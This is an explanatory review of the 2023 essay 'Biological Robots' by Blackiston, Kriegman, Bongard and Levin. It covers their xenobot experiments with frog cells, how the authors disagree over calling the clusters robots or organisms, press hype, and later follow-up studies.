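# "Biological Robots: Perspectives on an Emerging Interdisciplinary Field" by Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and Levin (2023)

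## What is the essay, and what experiments is it about?

In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and Levin discuss xenobots, small moving clusters of cells from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. *Soft Robotics* published the essay online on 20 April 2023 as an "invited perspective", a label that journals give to commentary rather than new results. The four had made the xenobots themselves, and the essay is their reply to some developmental biologists (scientists who study how embryos form) who had objected on social media to how the team described the xenobots. They state that the essay is not meant as a review of biological robots in general, and it does not survey what other laboratories have built from living muscle.

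Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2022) stated that purpose less plainly in the preprint they posted under the same title in July. There they said they would discuss issues where developmental biology, computer science and robotics meet. In the published abstract they instead promise to address "specific questions and critiques" of their own research programme, and they added the sentence about not writing a review.

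The authors wrote the introduction and conclusion together. The four commentaries in between are each signed by one author, and a table lists the authors' separate definitions of their terms. "Xenobot" has four entries in the table, and in his, Blackiston says he avoids the word. Most of the essay's claims are therefore those of a single author, and Blackiston warns that his views are not necessarily shared by his co-authors.

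Two of the four are biologists and two are computer scientists. Douglas Blackiston, a biologist at Tufts University, writes that he "envisioned and constructed" every design the team had so far made from cells. His earlier research included work on whether insects keep their memories through metamorphosis. Sam Kriegman began designing xenobots in simulation as a doctoral student at the University of Vermont, and was an assistant professor at Northwestern University by the time the essay appeared. His supervisor at Vermont was Josh Bongard, a professor of computer science who works on the automated design of robots, including their bodies. Michael Levin, a professor of biology at Tufts, studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies, particularly the electrical signals between them. The Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms lists Levin and Bongard as its co-founders on its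 *People* page. Blackiston and colleagues disclose at the end of the essay that Levin and Bongard also co-founded Fauna, a company that works on AI-designed biological robots.

All the experiments start from the animal cap, a region of the early frog embryo that normally forms skin and nervous tissue. If an experimenter cuts it out and leaves it alone in mild salt water, it rounds up and turns, over about five days, into a ball of skin covered in cilia. These hairlike structures beat and push the ball through the water. Kriegman points out in his commentary that young tadpoles glide in the same way and at the same speed.

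The team's computing work relies on evolutionary algorithms, in which nothing alive evolves. Kriegman (2020) explained in his doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine*, that the program scores a population of candidate designs, discards the worst, replaces them with randomly altered copies of the survivors, and repeats the process.

A machine runs under open-loop control when its movement does not adjust to what it senses. Blackiston compares the cilia and muscle in his constructs to a wind-up toy, which works this way. The authors disagree about whether xenobots do anything beyond open-loop control. Levin's group has since added nerve cells to xenobots, as Tufts University announced in *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System*. The essay concerns three earlier studies, none of which involved a nervous system.

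### Walking on heart muscle

In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues asked whether a body designed on a computer would move as predicted when built from living tissue. Blackiston had first built constructs by hand, using frog skin cells as passive structure and heart cells as small motors. According to GESDA's *Xenobots and computer-designed organisms*, the team learned enough from these about how the arrangement of cells affects movement for Bongard and Kriegman to write a simulation.

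In the simulation, a body is a stack of small cubes. Each position holds a passive cube (skin), a contracting cube (heart muscle) or nothing. The evolutionary algorithm scored each body by how far it got from its starting point in ten seconds, with the muscle cubes contracting twice a second. The team ran the search 100 times from different random starting populations and kept the best design from each run.

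The first designs were unusable. Kriegman and colleagues had simulated dry land and let the algorithm tune the timing of every muscle cube, and the best-performing designs bounded along with no part touching the ground for 47% of the gait cycle on average. The best of them contained no passive tissue, according to *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* (2023), a patent application that covers the same work. Real constructs of this kind sink to the bottom of the dish and stay in contact with it. So the team simulated the bodies under water, with drag and buoyancy, and gave each muscle cube a random timing. The random timing shaped the designs most, because steady movement then had to come from the body's form and the placement of its muscle. The new designs touched the ground for 93.3% of the test period, up from 52.7%.

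The 100 winners then went through two filters. For the noise filter, the team repeatedly scrambled the muscle timing again and ranked the designs by how well they kept their speed, because a design that tolerates disturbance in simulation is more likely to survive the differences between a simulation and a real dish. The build filter removed designs that Blackiston could not make or that left no room for later additions. Young frog tissue closes gaps narrower than 100 micrometres, about 12% of the body's length, as it heals. The filter also removed designs that were more than half muscle, because muscle uses energy quickly and takes space that the team wanted to keep for other cell types. The highest-ranked design to pass both filters came from run 52.

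The experimenters built the robots by hand. They injected frog embryos at the four-cell stage with a messenger RNA that prevents ciliated cells from forming, so that any movement would have to come from the muscle. They cut animal caps from these embryos, laid heart-forming tissue from an older embryo between two of them, and let the layers heal together for an hour. They then carved the tissue towards the computer's design with forceps and a cautery wire 13 micrometres thick. This left a mass of a few thousand cells, which Axios' *Frog cells can form a self-powered living robot* (2021) compared to a quarter of a poppy seed. In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Kriegman and colleagues concede that some steps of the pipeline still need manual intervention, which understates how much handwork the building stage took.

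The team made six copies of the design and filmed them in 27 ten-minute runs. The copies' direction of travel matched the direction in the simulation (P < 0.01, meaning that a match this good would occur by chance less than 1% of the time). The team then turned the same six copies upside down and filmed 22 more runs. Inverting the design reduced the distance it travelled both in simulation (P < 0.001) and in the dish (P < 0.0001).

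Turning the xenobots over is a good control because an upside-down xenobot has the same cells and the same amount of muscle, and differs only in how its shape meets the floor. The drop in distance is therefore hard to attribute to anything but the design. But the result rests on six bodies built to a single plan, and Kriegman and colleagues claim success only "for at least one design". The simulated and real bodies matched in their direction of travel and in the effect of turning them over, which is much less than matching a predicted path. The real heart cells also began to beat in sync, which the simulation had left out, and this helped the bodies move.

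Walking was one of four behaviours for which the team ran the pipeline, and the evidence for the other three is more mixed. Built xenobots swept loose dye particles into heaps over 24 hours, and the patent application describes a control in which the same particles did not gather without xenobots. Pairs of simulated bodies collided, stuck together and circled each other for a few turns, and so did real ones. Some simulated bodies had also developed a hole through the middle, which reduced drag, and the team saw that the hole could serve as a pouch for carrying an object. A new search, scored by how far a body carried an object in its pouch, produced good carriers, but only in simulation. The experimenters did make a body with a hole from frog tissue, but without heart muscle.

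### Swimming with cilia

In the next study, *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (*Science Robotics*, 31 March 2021), Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues no longer used muscle or carving. They let the tissue grow cilia, which had been suppressed in the first study. The cells gathered into spheres by themselves, without a scaffold, and swam. Frog skin normally develops cilia, so this required no genome editing, and the team argues that the method's simplicity makes it practical to produce xenobots in large numbers. They also report that the spheres heal after damage, and they built a computer model to predict what a swarm of them might usefully do.

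Blackiston agrees in the essay that the simplest of these constructs are plain animal caps, and that biologists have reported for decades that such tissue can propel itself. No computer designed the shape of these simplest constructs. He says the study's contribution was to measure how fast ciliated tissue moves and how long it lasts, figures that went into the later simulations.

In one part of the paper, the team did add something that frog skin lacks, a photoconvertible protein whose fluorescence changes colour under light of a particular wavelength. A xenobot with this protein carries a visible record of whether such light has fallen on it. The team calls this a proof of principle for a "writable molecular memory". As with exposed film, a person can read the record afterwards, in this case under a microscope, but the team did not report that the record changed how the xenobot swims.

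### Making copies from loose cells

Both of these studies had shown xenobots heaping up particles as they moved about. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, replaced the particles with living frog cells. "Kinematic" self-replication means making new units by moving and gathering loose parts, where ordinary organisms grow and then divide, bud or give birth. (Critics dispute whether "replication" is the right word for what follows.)

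The procedure begins with twelve ciliated spheres of about 3,000 cells each, five or six days old. The experimenters separate the cells of animal caps from about thirty other embryos, spread them over the floor of a dish 60 millimetres across, and place the twelve spheres in the middle. They leave the dish untouched for 20 hours with the lamps off, because heat from the lamps had stirred the water. As the spheres swim, they push loose cells together. The cells stick to each other on contact, and a pile of at least 50 or so compacts and develops over about five days into a new ciliated sphere that can swim. The experimenters move these offspring to a clean dish to mature, pick the twelve largest, and put them among a fresh supply of loose cells. In dishes with loose cells but no swimming spheres, no offspring formed at any density the team tried, so the parents' movement makes the piles.

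In four of five trials, plain spheres produced only one generation of offspring. The fifth trial, which had the densest supply of loose cells at 150 per square millimetre, produced two. Offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation until they were too small to develop into swimmers.

Kriegman and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better shape of parent. Each candidate shape went into a simulated dish as a swarm of nine, and the program gave it the score

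f = s/p + g

where g is the number of generations the swarm completed, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile must reach to become an offspring. The fraction s/p matters because most random shapes never replicate at all. It gives credit for a near miss, so the search can tell a shape that almost works from one that does nothing. Over 49 separate searches, the best shape that the team could also build was a semitorus, a thick letter C whose narrow mouth catches loose cells and holds them together.

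The experimenters sculpted semitori from frog tissue and ran three trials, which reached two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut short the trial that reached two. The semitori averaged three generations and the spheres 1.2. Kriegman and colleagues call this an increase of 250%, but it is 2.5 times as many, an increase of 150%. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.019), but with only three semitorus trials and five sphere trials, a few contrary results could overturn it. The team also took extra care against fungus in the last two semitorus trials. However, the semitori did better despite having fewer loose cells, 61 to 91 per square millimetre, than the one sphere trial that reached a second generation.

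The offspring of a semitorus are spheres, because the experimenters carved the original parents into the designed shape and the offspring don't inherit it. The most likely explanation for the longer runs is that the C-shaped parents gather bigger piles, which make bigger spheres, and these can go through more rounds of shrinking before they fail. This fits the data from all eight trials, where the size of the first generation of offspring closely tracked the number of generations that followed (a rank correlation of 0.93).

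The paper ends by forecasting, entirely in simulation, what replicating machines might do as a side effect of moving. Simulated semitori moved among batteries, lights and sticky wires, and occasionally pushed a wire into place and completed a circuit. After each round, the program divided the offspring between two new dishes. After 50 divisions, 5,024 lights had come on, and the total had grown roughly with the square of the number of divisions. That growth depends on someone supplying loose frog cells at an ever faster rate.

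## Is a cluster of frog cells a robot?

Blackiston and colleagues put "biological robots" in their title but never define the term. They define five terms in a table, but not "robot" or "organism". In the introduction they ask what a robot, a machine, an organoid (a small lab-grown tissue that imitates part of an organ) and an organism are, but say only that usage varies with a writer's training, journal and audience. They also don't say what the field as a whole includes. Most of what they say about robots is in reply to the developmental biologists.

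### The animal cap objection

Blackiston reports that the most common complaint is that the team has neither made a robot nor engineered anything. Critics say the team cut out an animal cap, which embryologists have done for decades, and gave it a new name. The journalist Claire Evans, in Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, also found this to be the most common complaint on social media. When Evans interviewed the team in the spring of 2021 for the newsletter *But then people argue, what's life?*, Kriegman had just been arguing on Twitter with biologists who objected to the word "robot". He suggested that roboticists accept the idea more easily because their field is younger and has had many failures.

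Blackiston concedes that the simplest designs are animal caps, and says he would not claim to have found anything new or unexpected in the tissue. But he thinks the critics take a narrow view because they overlook the other designs, which range from bodies driven only by muscle to bodies driven only by cilia, and from plain balls to carved shapes with muscle in chosen places. He calls this an advance not in developmental biology but in "materials synthetic biology", meaning engineering with living tissue.

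The strength of this reply depends on the study. The objection fails against the walkers, because they had heart muscle built into them and no animal cap does. It mostly succeeds against the plain swimming spheres, however useful the team's measurements of them were. The replication study falls somewhere in between, since it used both plain spheres and carved shapes. Blackiston himself lists as a future goal behaviour that nobody would predict from an ordinary animal cap.

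Asked whether xenobots are engineered or natural, Levin instead replies "Yes, both", because an engineer can work by removing constraints as well as by adding parts. "In xenobots, nothing was added", he writes, which is true of the plain spheres but not of the walkers. If removing tissue from an embryo counts as engineering, then the team engineered its spheres, but embryologists have also been engineering xenobots for decades without calling them that, which is close to the critics' point.

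### Tests for being a robot

Blackiston holds that "rational design, autonomy, and ability to do human specified work" make something a robot, whatever its material. He notes that roboticists already apply the term to pine cones and oat seeds that move with changes in moisture, to liquid droplets, and to a living nematode worm that researchers steer with light. If these qualify, frog tissue can't be ruled out because of its material alone. The worm is an odd example, though, because nobody designed its body.

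Blackiston does not say how much autonomy a robot needs or what counts as work. He compares his own machines to wind-up toys. A wind-up toy also has a designer, runs unattended once wound, and does what its maker wanted, so it is hard to see which of his conditions would exclude it. He may have noticed this difficulty, since he adds that the designs will move "from biomachine toward biobot proper" as they come to sense and respond to their surroundings. This seems to be a further condition, and by his own account the existing constructs don't meet it.

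Kriegman bases his answer on how xenobots are made. "Parts of animals are not robots", he writes, but once people combine and shape those parts to get a behaviour they want, he calls the resulting artefact a robot. In 2021 he had given Evans another reason, that a xenobot does useful work or "the rudiments of useful work". That test would be hard for him to defend now, because he says in the essay that xenobots are not yet useful and cannot solve any problems. The team has met the easier test of shaping tissue for a purpose.

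In their joint conclusion, Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and Levin say that no particular material, origin or method of control is essential to robotics. This removes some objections to calling a cluster of frog cells a robot, but it doesn't give a reason to call it one, since the same point would apply to an oak tree. The conclusion's opening sentence is more useful. It describes robotics as an attempt to engineer useful, at least partly autonomous artefacts that remind people of organisms. The word "attempt" means that a machine that does nothing useful yet can still belong to robotics.

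Blackiston, in Dazed's *OK, what's up with these self-replicating 'living robots'?*, and Bongard, in Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* (2022), also pointed out that the word "robot" comes from a Czech play of about a century ago, in which Karel Čapek imagined robots made of organic matter. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks robots must be metal, but it doesn't address the biologists' complaint that nobody had engineered the cluster of cells.

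### What the authors call their machines

The table shows how much the authors' definitions differ. For Kriegman, "xenobot" means the same as "reconfigurable organism", which the team defines as a living system that someone has rearranged for a purpose set in advance. For Levin, a xenobot is a "proto-organism" that frog ectoderm (the outer layer of the embryo) forms by default once it no longer receives signals from the other cells.

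Bongard defines a xenobot as a "particular set of trajectories through frog attractor space". An attractor is a state that a changing system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. A frog embryo usually develops into a tadpole and then a frog, and Bongard's idea is that changing the cells' surroundings or rearranging the tissue can lead the same cells to a different stable form. He does not say which set of trajectories makes a xenobot, so we can't use his definition to decide a disputed case.

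Blackiston avoids the word because he considers it "nontechnical", and he notes that the team left it out of its first paper, and out of the third after feedback from other scientists. Kriegman is more relaxed about it and suggests that if someone builds such machines from elephant cells (*Loxodonta*), people may call them "loxobots".

The two biologists, Blackiston and Levin, define "biomachine" differently. Blackiston applies the word to the team's constructs when someone designs or uses the constructs' behaviour for a set purpose. Levin applies it more broadly, to anything with at least some living parts that is arranged so that an engineer or a medical worker has some control over it for a useful end. His definition would include machines made mostly of rubber.

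The sharpest disagreement is over the word "organism". Blackiston says the designs are not organisms "by any definition", although he also says that biologists have no working definition of the word. He told Evans, for Pioneer Works, that ten biologists asked for one would disagree fiercely. His co-authors write "computer-designed organism" for the public, but he would write "computer-designed living system". He was less strict in 2021, when he said in Digital Trends' *Meet the Xenobots* that xenobots fell short of the classical definition because they could not reproduce, but that one might class them as an "imperfect organism". Bongard said in the same article that they had traits of both robots and organisms.

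The replication study came out later that year but did not remove Blackiston's objection. He told Dazed that the team had chosen "replicate" because "reproduce" carries many biological conditions, and that nothing passes from one generation to the next. His own university was less careful, and Tufts Now's *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021) announced "a new biological organism".

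### Four cases

The authors don't run their tests over a list of examples. Taken literally, the tests give these answers for four constructs:

| | Blackiston's test for a robot | Kriegman's test for a robot | Joint description of robotics | Levin's definition of a xenobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched animal cap | No | No | No | Yes |
| Muscle-driven walker | Yes, if walking is work | Yes | Yes, as an attempt | No |
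| Semitorus replicator | Yes, with much human help | Yes | Yes, as an attempt | No, but its offspring come close |
| Biohybrid swimmer | Yes, if it is autonomous enough | Yes, but not "fully biological" | Yes, as an attempt | No |

An untouched animal cap swims, holds its shape and heals without help, and Kriegman counts much the same abilities as autonomy. It is not a robot, because nobody designed it, and Blackiston wants scientists to keep calling it an animal cap. But his definition of "biomachine" is looser and covers movement that someone has either designed *or used* for a task. An unmodified ball of skin becomes a biomachine if someone places it among loose particles to sweep them up, while an identical ball is not one if a biologist is studying its cilia.

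The walker is the easiest case for everyone except Levin. A computer designed it and it needs no outside stimulus to move, so the only doubt is whether covering distance counts as work. But it doesn't fit Levin's definition, because it contains heart muscle and Blackiston carved it, so it is not something that ectoderm forms by default. Levin doesn't follow this definition in his commentary, where he uses "xenobots" for the whole family.

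The semitorus parent passes Kriegman's test, because people shaped it to gather cells. Nobody shaped its round offspring, although the experimenters did supply the loose cells so that piles would form. A robot may therefore have offspring that are not robots. Levin's definition points the other way, because the offspring became round by themselves and the parent did not. Kriegman and Levin co-wrote the paper, but by their own definitions they would call different generations xenobots.

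One biohybrid swimmer, described by Evans, is a small ray that a Harvard team made in 2016 from rubber, gold and rat heart cells. It clearly has a design and a task, but its autonomy is less clear. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, state that biohybrid robots of this kind need external stimulation to propel themselves. That is too broad, since the essay's reference list includes a biohybrid fish whose makers call it "autonomously swimming". But if the claim holds for the ray, the ray is less autonomous than an animal cap, yet most people would call the ray a robot and not the cap. In these cases, design decides the answer much more than autonomy does.

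### How the wording changed

Blackiston, the first author, became more guarded between the preprint and the journal article. His preferred term changed from "biological robots" to "biomachines". He first wrote that there was "no difference" between a robot made of muscle on a synthetic scaffold and one made of muscle on a living scaffold, then changed this to "little difference" without saying what the difference is. The preprint defines robots by their "design principles and function". The stricter test, which includes autonomy and specified work, and the remark about a "biobot proper" appear only in the article.

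Smaller edits follow the same pattern. The description of team members changes from "use differing vocabulary" in the preprint to "disagree regarding the correct vocabulary" in the journal. The journal version also omits "living robots" from the list of names in use, though Blackiston himself had proposed that name to Evans in 2021. He had already rejected the word "organism" in the preprint, and later added "by any definition".

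Later papers from Levin's laboratory have not followed his advice on labels. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, use "basal Xenobots" for animal caps grown until they swam, with "no sculpting or engineering". They clearly identify the starting tissue, and they defend the separate name by arguing that a body that moves by itself is closer to a proto-organism than to a typical organoid. Fotowat and colleagues call the same kind of tissue a "biobot", the word that Blackiston was reserving for machines that can sense and respond. In *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (2025), a paper on moving clusters of human cells, "biobot" also covers wholly artificial machines that are only inspired by living things.

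### Hype and the press

In late 2021, John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected to the word "replicate". Evans reports in Pioneer Works that Timmer found the research interesting but argued that xenobots don't make true copies of themselves. Timmer thought the team had improved a way for moving clusters to gather other cells into smaller clusters. He also partly blamed the team for the exaggerated headlines, because it used terms loosely. Evans thought Timmer went too far in calling the team "inherently lazy", and suggested that such projects become scapegoats for the publicity that scientists increasingly need to win funding.

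Timmer is right about the semitorus, which has spheres for offspring. His point is weaker for spherical parents, whose offspring are the same kind of object, though they shrink with each generation. Kriegman and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the clusters make others that "look and move like they do", which is true of the spheres but not of the design the team was promoting. The Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* went further. It used the word that Blackiston says the team avoided, and said that the new xenobots build copies of themselves "Again and again", though the longest run lasted four generations. Blackiston is much more sober in the essay, describing replication as "a fragile process" that depends on careful adjustment by the investigator.

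Paul Knoepfler, a stem cell biologist, made a broader charge of hype. In *Xenobots* (2021), written before the replication study, he accepted that the cells are alive but compared the clusters to a skin biopsy or a plucked hair, which also stay alive for a time without being organisms. He disliked the claim that they were "entirely new life-forms" and a video in which the team compared them to sheepdogs. He doubted that they "work together", since they have no nervous system and particles can clump without cooperating. Some of his doubts were too strong. He wrote that the clusters live for "some hours", but they last more than a week. He also said he had not seen them walk, although the same page reproduces a caption describing 27 runs by the walkers. He still called the work "very cool" and left open whether it was a breakthrough.

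Knoepfler returned to the naming question in *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids* (2024). He suggested that the main difference may be purpose, with a biobot intended as a machine for a job and an organoid as a model of an organ. He guessed that engineers tend to see robots where developmental biologists see miniature organs. Blackiston's rule for "biomachine" similarly depends on purpose. If both are right, "robot", like "paperweight", describes what someone intends to do with an object, and examining the cells could not show whether the word applies.

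Blackiston shares much of the critics' unease about publicity, though the preprint doesn't discuss it. He writes that several periodicals have implied or stated that the constructs have some degree of cognition, or that the cells come up with new functions without an investigator's design, and that the data support neither claim. Corrections are hard to get because a website's publisher often controls the article once the journalist has finished, and some publishers refused to make them. He took his name off several articles, but admits that this solved little because they stayed online.

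He does not recommend silence, because scientists who refuse to comment remove a check on sensational reporting. But he sees a conflict of interest in courting the press, because the scientist is "both producing and selling the product", and he expects the temptation to grow as private money funds more research. He welcomes criticism on social media and thanks the community for it, but asks critics to target the result and not the person. He also says he has fallen short as a communicator "on several occasions".

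He blames periodicals for the misreporting, but one of the two claims he rejects, that the cells form a creature by themselves, also came from Levin, the senior author. A journalist who made that claim could have been quoting Levin accurately. Levin told Nautilus that skin cells "spontaneously create a novel creature with repurposed machinery", and in his own part of the essay he argues that these cells form a self-moving proto-organism by default.

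## What do the authors think the machines show, and what research do they want?

The authors disagree most over whether xenobots have revealed anything new about cells. Levin argues in his part of the essay that they have. He says that other tissues in the embryo restrict frog skin cells to a "mundane two-dimensional lifestyle" as a barrier against germs. When separated from those tissues, the cells form a swimming body that can replicate, rather than dying or wandering off. Evolution never selected frogs for this, so Levin asks what else these cells, and all other cells, can do in unfamiliar surroundings.

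Blackiston sees no such surprise, as his comparison with wind-up toys suggests. He says the cilia and muscles behave in a "predictable and stereotyped manner", and that the team achieved replication by exploiting that predictability.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a surprise. Levin means that nobody could have predicted the behaviour from the frog's genome and current models. He adds that the same is true of the ordinary shapes of animals and plants, so a tadpole would also count as a surprise. Blackiston means what would surprise an embryologist who knew the literature. That embryologist would already know that ciliated skin swims, and the team's first two studies had shown that moving bodies heap up particles. If the particles are sticky frog cells that round up into ciliated balls, offspring are not such a large step. Both men can be right, and Levin concedes that such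 abilities can be explained "after their discovery" by cilia, adhesion proteins and physics.

That concession explains his most useful proposal, that readers should predict what else such cells can and cannot do and register their predictions in advance. Blackiston's view would gain support if embryologists' registered predictions came true. Their failure alone would show only that the cells are hard to predict, and Levin's ideas would have to lead to better predictions to gain support.

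### Can a xenobot sense or learn?

The authors disagree less about cognition than the press coverage suggests. Levin writes that "No claims have yet been made" about how much agency xenobots have, although he thinks people are bad at recognising intelligence in unfamiliar bodies and wants research on xenobots' intelligence. Kriegman calls xenobots autonomous and adaptive but not intelligent. Their cells can sense things and signal to their neighbours, but he knows of no mechanism that links sensing to movement across the whole body. Their movement fits a model of motors that run without sensory input, and their healing fits a model of particles that stick together on contact.

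He admits that a xenobot can look curious. It may suddenly turn around, or return repeatedly to an object as if examining it. But he points out that a bundle of motors with no sensors does the same when something tips it over, because the same motors drive it along a different path in each orientation.

Abramson and Levin (2021), in *Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning*, pictured xenobots orbiting a speck of material and getting through mazes, but called the xenobots' capacity to learn "as yet unknown". Xenobots might do both without sensing their surroundings, since a body that swims in circles will orbit whatever lies inside the circle, and walls will guide anything that keeps moving.

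So watching xenobots swim cannot show whether they sense or learn. To show sensing, an experimenter would need a stimulus that reaches the cells without pushing or tipping the body. The xenobot would have to change course in response, and stop doing so once the experimenter disabled the suspected sensor but left the cilia working. For learning, Abramson and Levin recommend starting with habituation, in which the response to a repeated stimulus fades. A harder test gives the same subject two signals and follows only one of them with a consequence. If the subject comes to respond differently to the two, it has learned. They insist on control groups, which matter here because a damaged or exhausted xenobot would also respond less and less.

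Xenobots might be able to habituate even though they have no neurons. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) describes habituation in *Stentor*, a single-celled organism. With each jolt, the cells became less likely to react, apparently because calcium flowed in and triggered an enzyme that attached chemical tags to certain proteins. A xenobot that habituated would be changing its behavior in response to experience, which a wind-up toy can't do.

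### Steering cells instead of placing them

Levin calls living cells an "agential material". Cells act on their own, and he also credits them with preferred states and some "decision-making capacity". Steel and wood only keep their shape, so an engineer has to put every part in place. Levin therefore thinks engineers working with cells will get the best results by changing the signals they receive, or removing the signals that hold them back, and then letting the cells arrange themselves. In Scientific American's *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’* he described this as "a collaboration with your material".

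Xenobots are his main example, since the cells of a plain sphere assemble themselves. He argues that their offspring form in the same way, because the parents affect only the size and makeup of each pile. He compares steering cells without editing their genes to programmers' shift from rewiring computers to giving them instructions. One drawback he mentions is that robots made of cells, unlike those made of passive parts, can get cancer, which he describes as components defecting from the goals of the whole.

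The practical half of the idea fits the plain spheres well, but it fits the other designs less well. Whenever the team wanted a particular movement, Blackiston carved the tissue or put muscle in chosen places, and relied on the cells mainly to heal together. The half about decisions has less support, since Kriegman's sticky particles heal without deciding anything. Levin's definition at least suggests a test, because it depends on which way of building works best. Someone could pick a target shape and compare steering the cells towards it with placing them by hand.

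Some outside theorists have accepted the stronger reading. In *Wetware network-based AI*, Damiano, Fleres and colleagues (2026) credit xenobots with minimal autonomy and "environmental memory", though they note that builders still shape the tissue from the top down and that frog cells have limits inherited from evolution. The team's 2021 light experiment only weakly supports such a memory. According to University of Vermont's *Scientists create next generation living robots*, ten xenobots swam for two hours around a surface with one lit spot, and three changed from green to red. But a protein the team had added produced the colour change, so it is not evidence of memory in the cells themselves.

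### Bongard's three divisions

Bongard complains that scientists divide nature in ways that suit human minds. He thinks xenobots undermine three of these divisions, and he wants researchers to set these divisions aside when they explore "total morphospace", the whole range of possible bodies.

One division separates genotype, an organism's genes, from phenotype, its body and behaviour. Bongard argues that genes, surroundings and body form a single system in which each affects the others, because frog cells with unaltered DNA can settle into a form quite unlike a frog. Pai and colleagues later compared gene activity in three samples of 50 pooled xenobots and three samples of ten pooled embryos of the same age. After excluding genes typical of skin, they found 537 that were more active in the xenobots, including genes for cilia, stress and immune responses, and detecting sound. They conclude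 that a body's form and behaviour can drive its gene activity, as well as the other way round.

The comparison is not ideal for this purpose because the controls were whole embryos, in which the layer that gives rise to skin makes up only about a tenth of the tissue, rather than skin from intact tadpoles. The list of skin genes to subtract also came from younger embryos, so some of the 537 may be genes that frog skin normally switches on later. Pai and colleagues acknowledge the age gap, but argue that skin cells have already taken on their final types by the younger stage. Even if every gene on the list belongs there, biologists still need the division between genes and bodies to say that the same genes produced a different body.

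Bongard also rejects the division between body and brain, which he traces to Descartes. He describes a xenobot's "brain" as the net result of electrical, mechanical and chemical signals between its cells. But Kriegman writes in the same essay that he knows of no way for those signals to guide the movement of the whole body. If Kriegman is right, xenobots show only that a body can swim without a brain.

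Bongard thinks the same dualism has misled AI research. In the 2023 article he wrote that the best AI without a body was "just as vulnerable" as ever to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool it) and to conditions unlike its training. He cited a 2021 preprint whose title concerns a different weakness, catastrophic interference, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The claim is also badly out of date. Bodiless AI models from 2025 and 2026 handle many more unfamiliar problems than those from 2021 did, although attackers can still find inputs that mislead them. Bongard added that networks without bodies cannot cause effects and reason about the results, but AI agents now routinely run programs, read the output and change their approach.

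His argument against separating tape from machine is more original. In Alan Turing's theoretical computer, a machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. John von Neumann later imagined a self-replicating machine whose tape describes the machine itself. The machine follows the description to build a copy of itself, then copies the tape for the new machine. Bongard points out that nothing in a xenobot spells out an instruction to "find loose cells and push them into copies of yourself". Its shape determines how it moves and whether it gathers cells, so he concludes that "the shape is the tape". *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (Bongard and Levin, 2023) also lists replicators without a tape as a counterexample to the division.

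The experiment supports part of this. Changing the parents' shape from a sphere to a C did change how long replication lasted, so shape acts partly as a program does. But the offspring don't inherit the C shape, as they would von Neumann's tape. The DNA in every loose cell is also much like a tape, since it carries the information for making cilia and the proteins that stick cells together. The parents don't copy this DNA, which comes in the loose cells that the experimenters supply. In any case, fires also replicate without a written plan, and nobody takes that as a reason to stop distinguishing programs from computers.

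Bongard and Levin have a more modest standard that suits the slogan better. They count anything as a computer to the extent that treating it as one helps someone predict and control it. Treating shape as the thing to program helped the team because it led them to search for better shapes. But the search needed only a simulation of bodies pushing cells around, and it would have worked just as well without the idea of a tape.

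### What each author wants next

Blackiston wants machines that sense and respond, and movement that nobody would predict from an ordinary animal cap. Kriegman also expects genetic changes to produce sense-guided behaviour and perhaps learning. His most specific request is for design software that improves designs by following gradients instead of trying random changes. Levin wants to find out what problems groups of cells can solve, and eventually to control anatomy with an "anatomical compiler", which would turn an engineer's description of a body part into the signals that make cells build it. Bongard asks for a change of attitude more than for any particular experiment. In the joint introduction, Blackiston and colleagues say that progress depends on a shared vocabulary, which the field still lacks.

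By the end of the year, *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) had partly answered Levin's question about other cells. It describes moving clusters called Anthrobots, each grown from a single adult human lung cell. The researchers grow each cluster for two weeks in extracellular matrix, the mesh of proteins that surrounds cells in the body, and then move it to a thinner medium. There its cilia drive it at 5 to 50 micrometres per second, in paths ranging from tight loops to straight lines.

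Self-propelled clusters therefore don't have to be made from frog cells or embryos. Blackiston's reply would still apply, though, because the lining of the human airway also has beating cilia, and tissue that moves fluid will move itself when it floats free. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* later reported that the cells' epigenetic age, an estimate of biological age from chemical marks on DNA, fell as they formed Anthrobots, which is harder to predict from the cilia alone.

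### Sound, chemicals and added neurons

Pai and colleagues tested whether xenobots respond to sound because their hearing genes were active. They vibrated the dish at 300 hertz, too softly to visibly move the liquid, and filmed each xenobot for ten minutes before, during and after. Seven swimming xenobots switched from circling to straighter paths, reached higher peak speeds (P < 0.01), and went back to circling afterwards. Nine xenobots that were one day old and had no cilia yet stayed still throughout, so the vibration was not simply pushing the xenobots along. Five embryos the same age as the swimmers kept gliding as before.

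This is the best evidence so far against the view that xenobots are like wind-up toys, but it isn't decisive. The experimenters had treated the embryos with tricaine, a drug that stops muscle movement by blocking sensory-motor responses, and it could have blocked the response they were looking for. Vibration might also change how a round body drags on the floor of the dish, which would alter its path without any sensing. The comparison with day-old xenobots can't rule this out because they were not swimming. Pai and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work. Disabling the hearing genes and repeating the test would be an obvious next step.

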